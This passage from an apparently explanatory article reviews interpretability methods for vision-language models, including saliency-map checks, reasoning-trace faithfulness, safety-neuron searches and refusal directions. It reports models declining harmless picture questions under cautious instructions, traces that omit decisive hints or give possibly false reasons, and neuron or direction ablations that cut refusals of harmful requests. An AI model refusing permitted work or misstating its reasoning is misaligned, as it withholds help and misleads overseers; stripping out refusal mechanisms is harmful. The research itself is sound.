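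A feature or neuron may also matter for only a few pictures. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) measured how neurons affect CLIP's output through later layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so a test on a few randomly chosen pictures could easily miss what it does.

### Checking the explanations

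An explanation can look convincing because it marks the object that a person would have looked at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simple check, which replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output. If a heat map explains what the network learned, it should change completely.

Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. The two guided methods mostly traced the edges in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would. Their maps of the apple would outline the fruit and the lettering whether or not CLIP had learned anything about either.

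Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can also score well on this check, because random-looking maps differ greatly from one another. Later versions try to correct for this. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced a different check, which deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and retrains the network without them. Retraining ensures that accuracy doesn't fall just because the network wasn't trained on pictures with missing pixels. If the deleted pixels mattered, accuracy should fall further than after deleting random pixels. Several popular methods did no better than random.

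Researchers can also test an explanation method on a case where they already know the cause. For example, removing the label from the apple changes the model's answer, so a heat map for "iPod" that marks only the fruit must be wrong. Methods that change a model's internals need two more checks. Changing random neurons or directions should have less effect than changing the ones the researchers identified, and the result should hold on pictures they didn't use to find the mechanism.

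### Reasoning traces

CLIP doesn't explain its answers, but many newer models produce a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace might include the sentence "The label reads iPod, but the object is a green apple." This is easier to read than a heat map, but it is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

One reason is that the model writes the trace as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. In the blind tests in *Mirage*, models described images they never received, so visual detail in a trace doesn't prove that the model received one.

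A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave models hints on text questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of them. The same year, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi found that vision-language models mentioned misleading cues even less often when the cues were in the image than in the text.

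Traces can still help researchers decide what to test. If a trace gives a label as the reason for an answer, a researcher can remove the label. If the answer and the trace both stay the same, the stated reason is probably false. If removing a label changes the answer but the label wasn't in the trace, the trace was incomplete.

### A search for safety neurons

Two studies from August 2026 show how far methods developed for text can explain refusals in vision-language models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li and colleagues looked for neurons that cause ten models to refuse harmful requests. They found that refusals depend mainly on neurons found with text, which supports the internal-shift account of why pictures weaken refusals.

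They began with about a million neurons per model and used probes to select some 2,000 whose values differed between refused and answered requests. They then set the most promising ones, one at a time, to their average value for harmless requests. A neuron counted only if this reduced refusals clearly more than the same change to 300 control neurons did. They then disabled the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can compensate for a missing one. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds.

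Disabling all the text neurons lowered refusals of written harmful requests by an average of 43 points across image conditions. When the request was neutral and only the picture was harmful, refusals fell by 20 points.

Disabling the few neurons found with harmful pictures lowered refusals by up to 40 points on pictures from the same collection. On new pictures, refusals changed by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Testing only on similar pictures would therefore have falsely suggested that these neurons were important. They had probably responded to something specific to the first collection, 82.5% of which came from a single dataset.

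Li and colleagues conclude that models spread their representation of visual safety over at least 50 directions, compared with about five for text. The evidence for these two numbers is weaker than the evidence for the neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. The effect levelled off early, but it was much smaller than the 21-point drop from disabling the text neurons on similar requests, so five directions can hardly be the whole mechanism. The comparison is inexact because the two tests counted refusals differently. Removing 50 visual directions lowered refusals by 53 points, but removing 50 random ones lowered them by 25.

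The search also covered only the language model, so it would have missed any mechanism for recognising harmful pictures in the vision encoder or the connector.

### Declining to answer harmless questions

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied why cautious instructions make models decline harmless questions about pictures. They told three models to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had previously answered every question, then declined 28% to 56% of them, depending on the benchmark.

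Either the model had stopped using the picture or it was withholding an answer it could have given. To find out, the researchers blurred each picture heavily and measured the change in the score of the first word of the reply:

image influence = score with the clear picture − score with the blurred picture

The picture still influenced the replies in which models declined to answer. But the first word of such a reply might be "Not", as in "Not visible", so the test shows that the picture affected the decision to decline, not that the model had worked out the answer. In some of the paper's results, the picture also had less influence on these replies in the later layers.

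In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers calculated a refusal direction from the questions the model declined and those it answered, then subtracted it from the model's vectors as it ran. The table shows the results with the cautious instruction still in place.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
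| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34% → 39% | 44% → 33% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33% → 45% | 40% → 30% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |

The direction clearly controls whether the models decline to answer. Gupta and Chakraborty also argue that removing it restores answers based on the picture. That fits the results for Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, where correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5, and for Phi-3-Vision on POPE. But for Qwen3-VL on POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions.

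The study also gives an example of an unreliable stated reason. When asked whether a picture contained a fork, Qwen3-VL answered "Yes" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. Either the first answer was a guess or the second gave a false reason, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

### Which text methods work on images

Methods that operate on internal vectors mostly transfer to vision-language models, because these models process pictures and words in the same layers. But methods that only work on words need a replacement or a new kind of test data.

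| Method for text models | Does it work on images? |
|---|---|
| Ranking influential words | No. Heat maps can rank regions, but they don't show what mattered within a region. |
| Deleting or replacing a word | Yes, if the edited picture still looks natural. |
| Training probes on internal vectors | Yes, with labelled pictures. They show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. |
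| Logit lens | Partly. It gives meaningful words for image positions only in later layers. |
| Swapping activations | Yes, but it needs pairs of pictures that match everywhere except in one detail. |
| Finding individual neurons | Partly. It worked for CLIP's concepts, but found no consistent set for refusing harmful pictures. |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, after new training on image vectors. |
| Reading the reasoning trace | Only as a source of ideas to test by changing the picture. |
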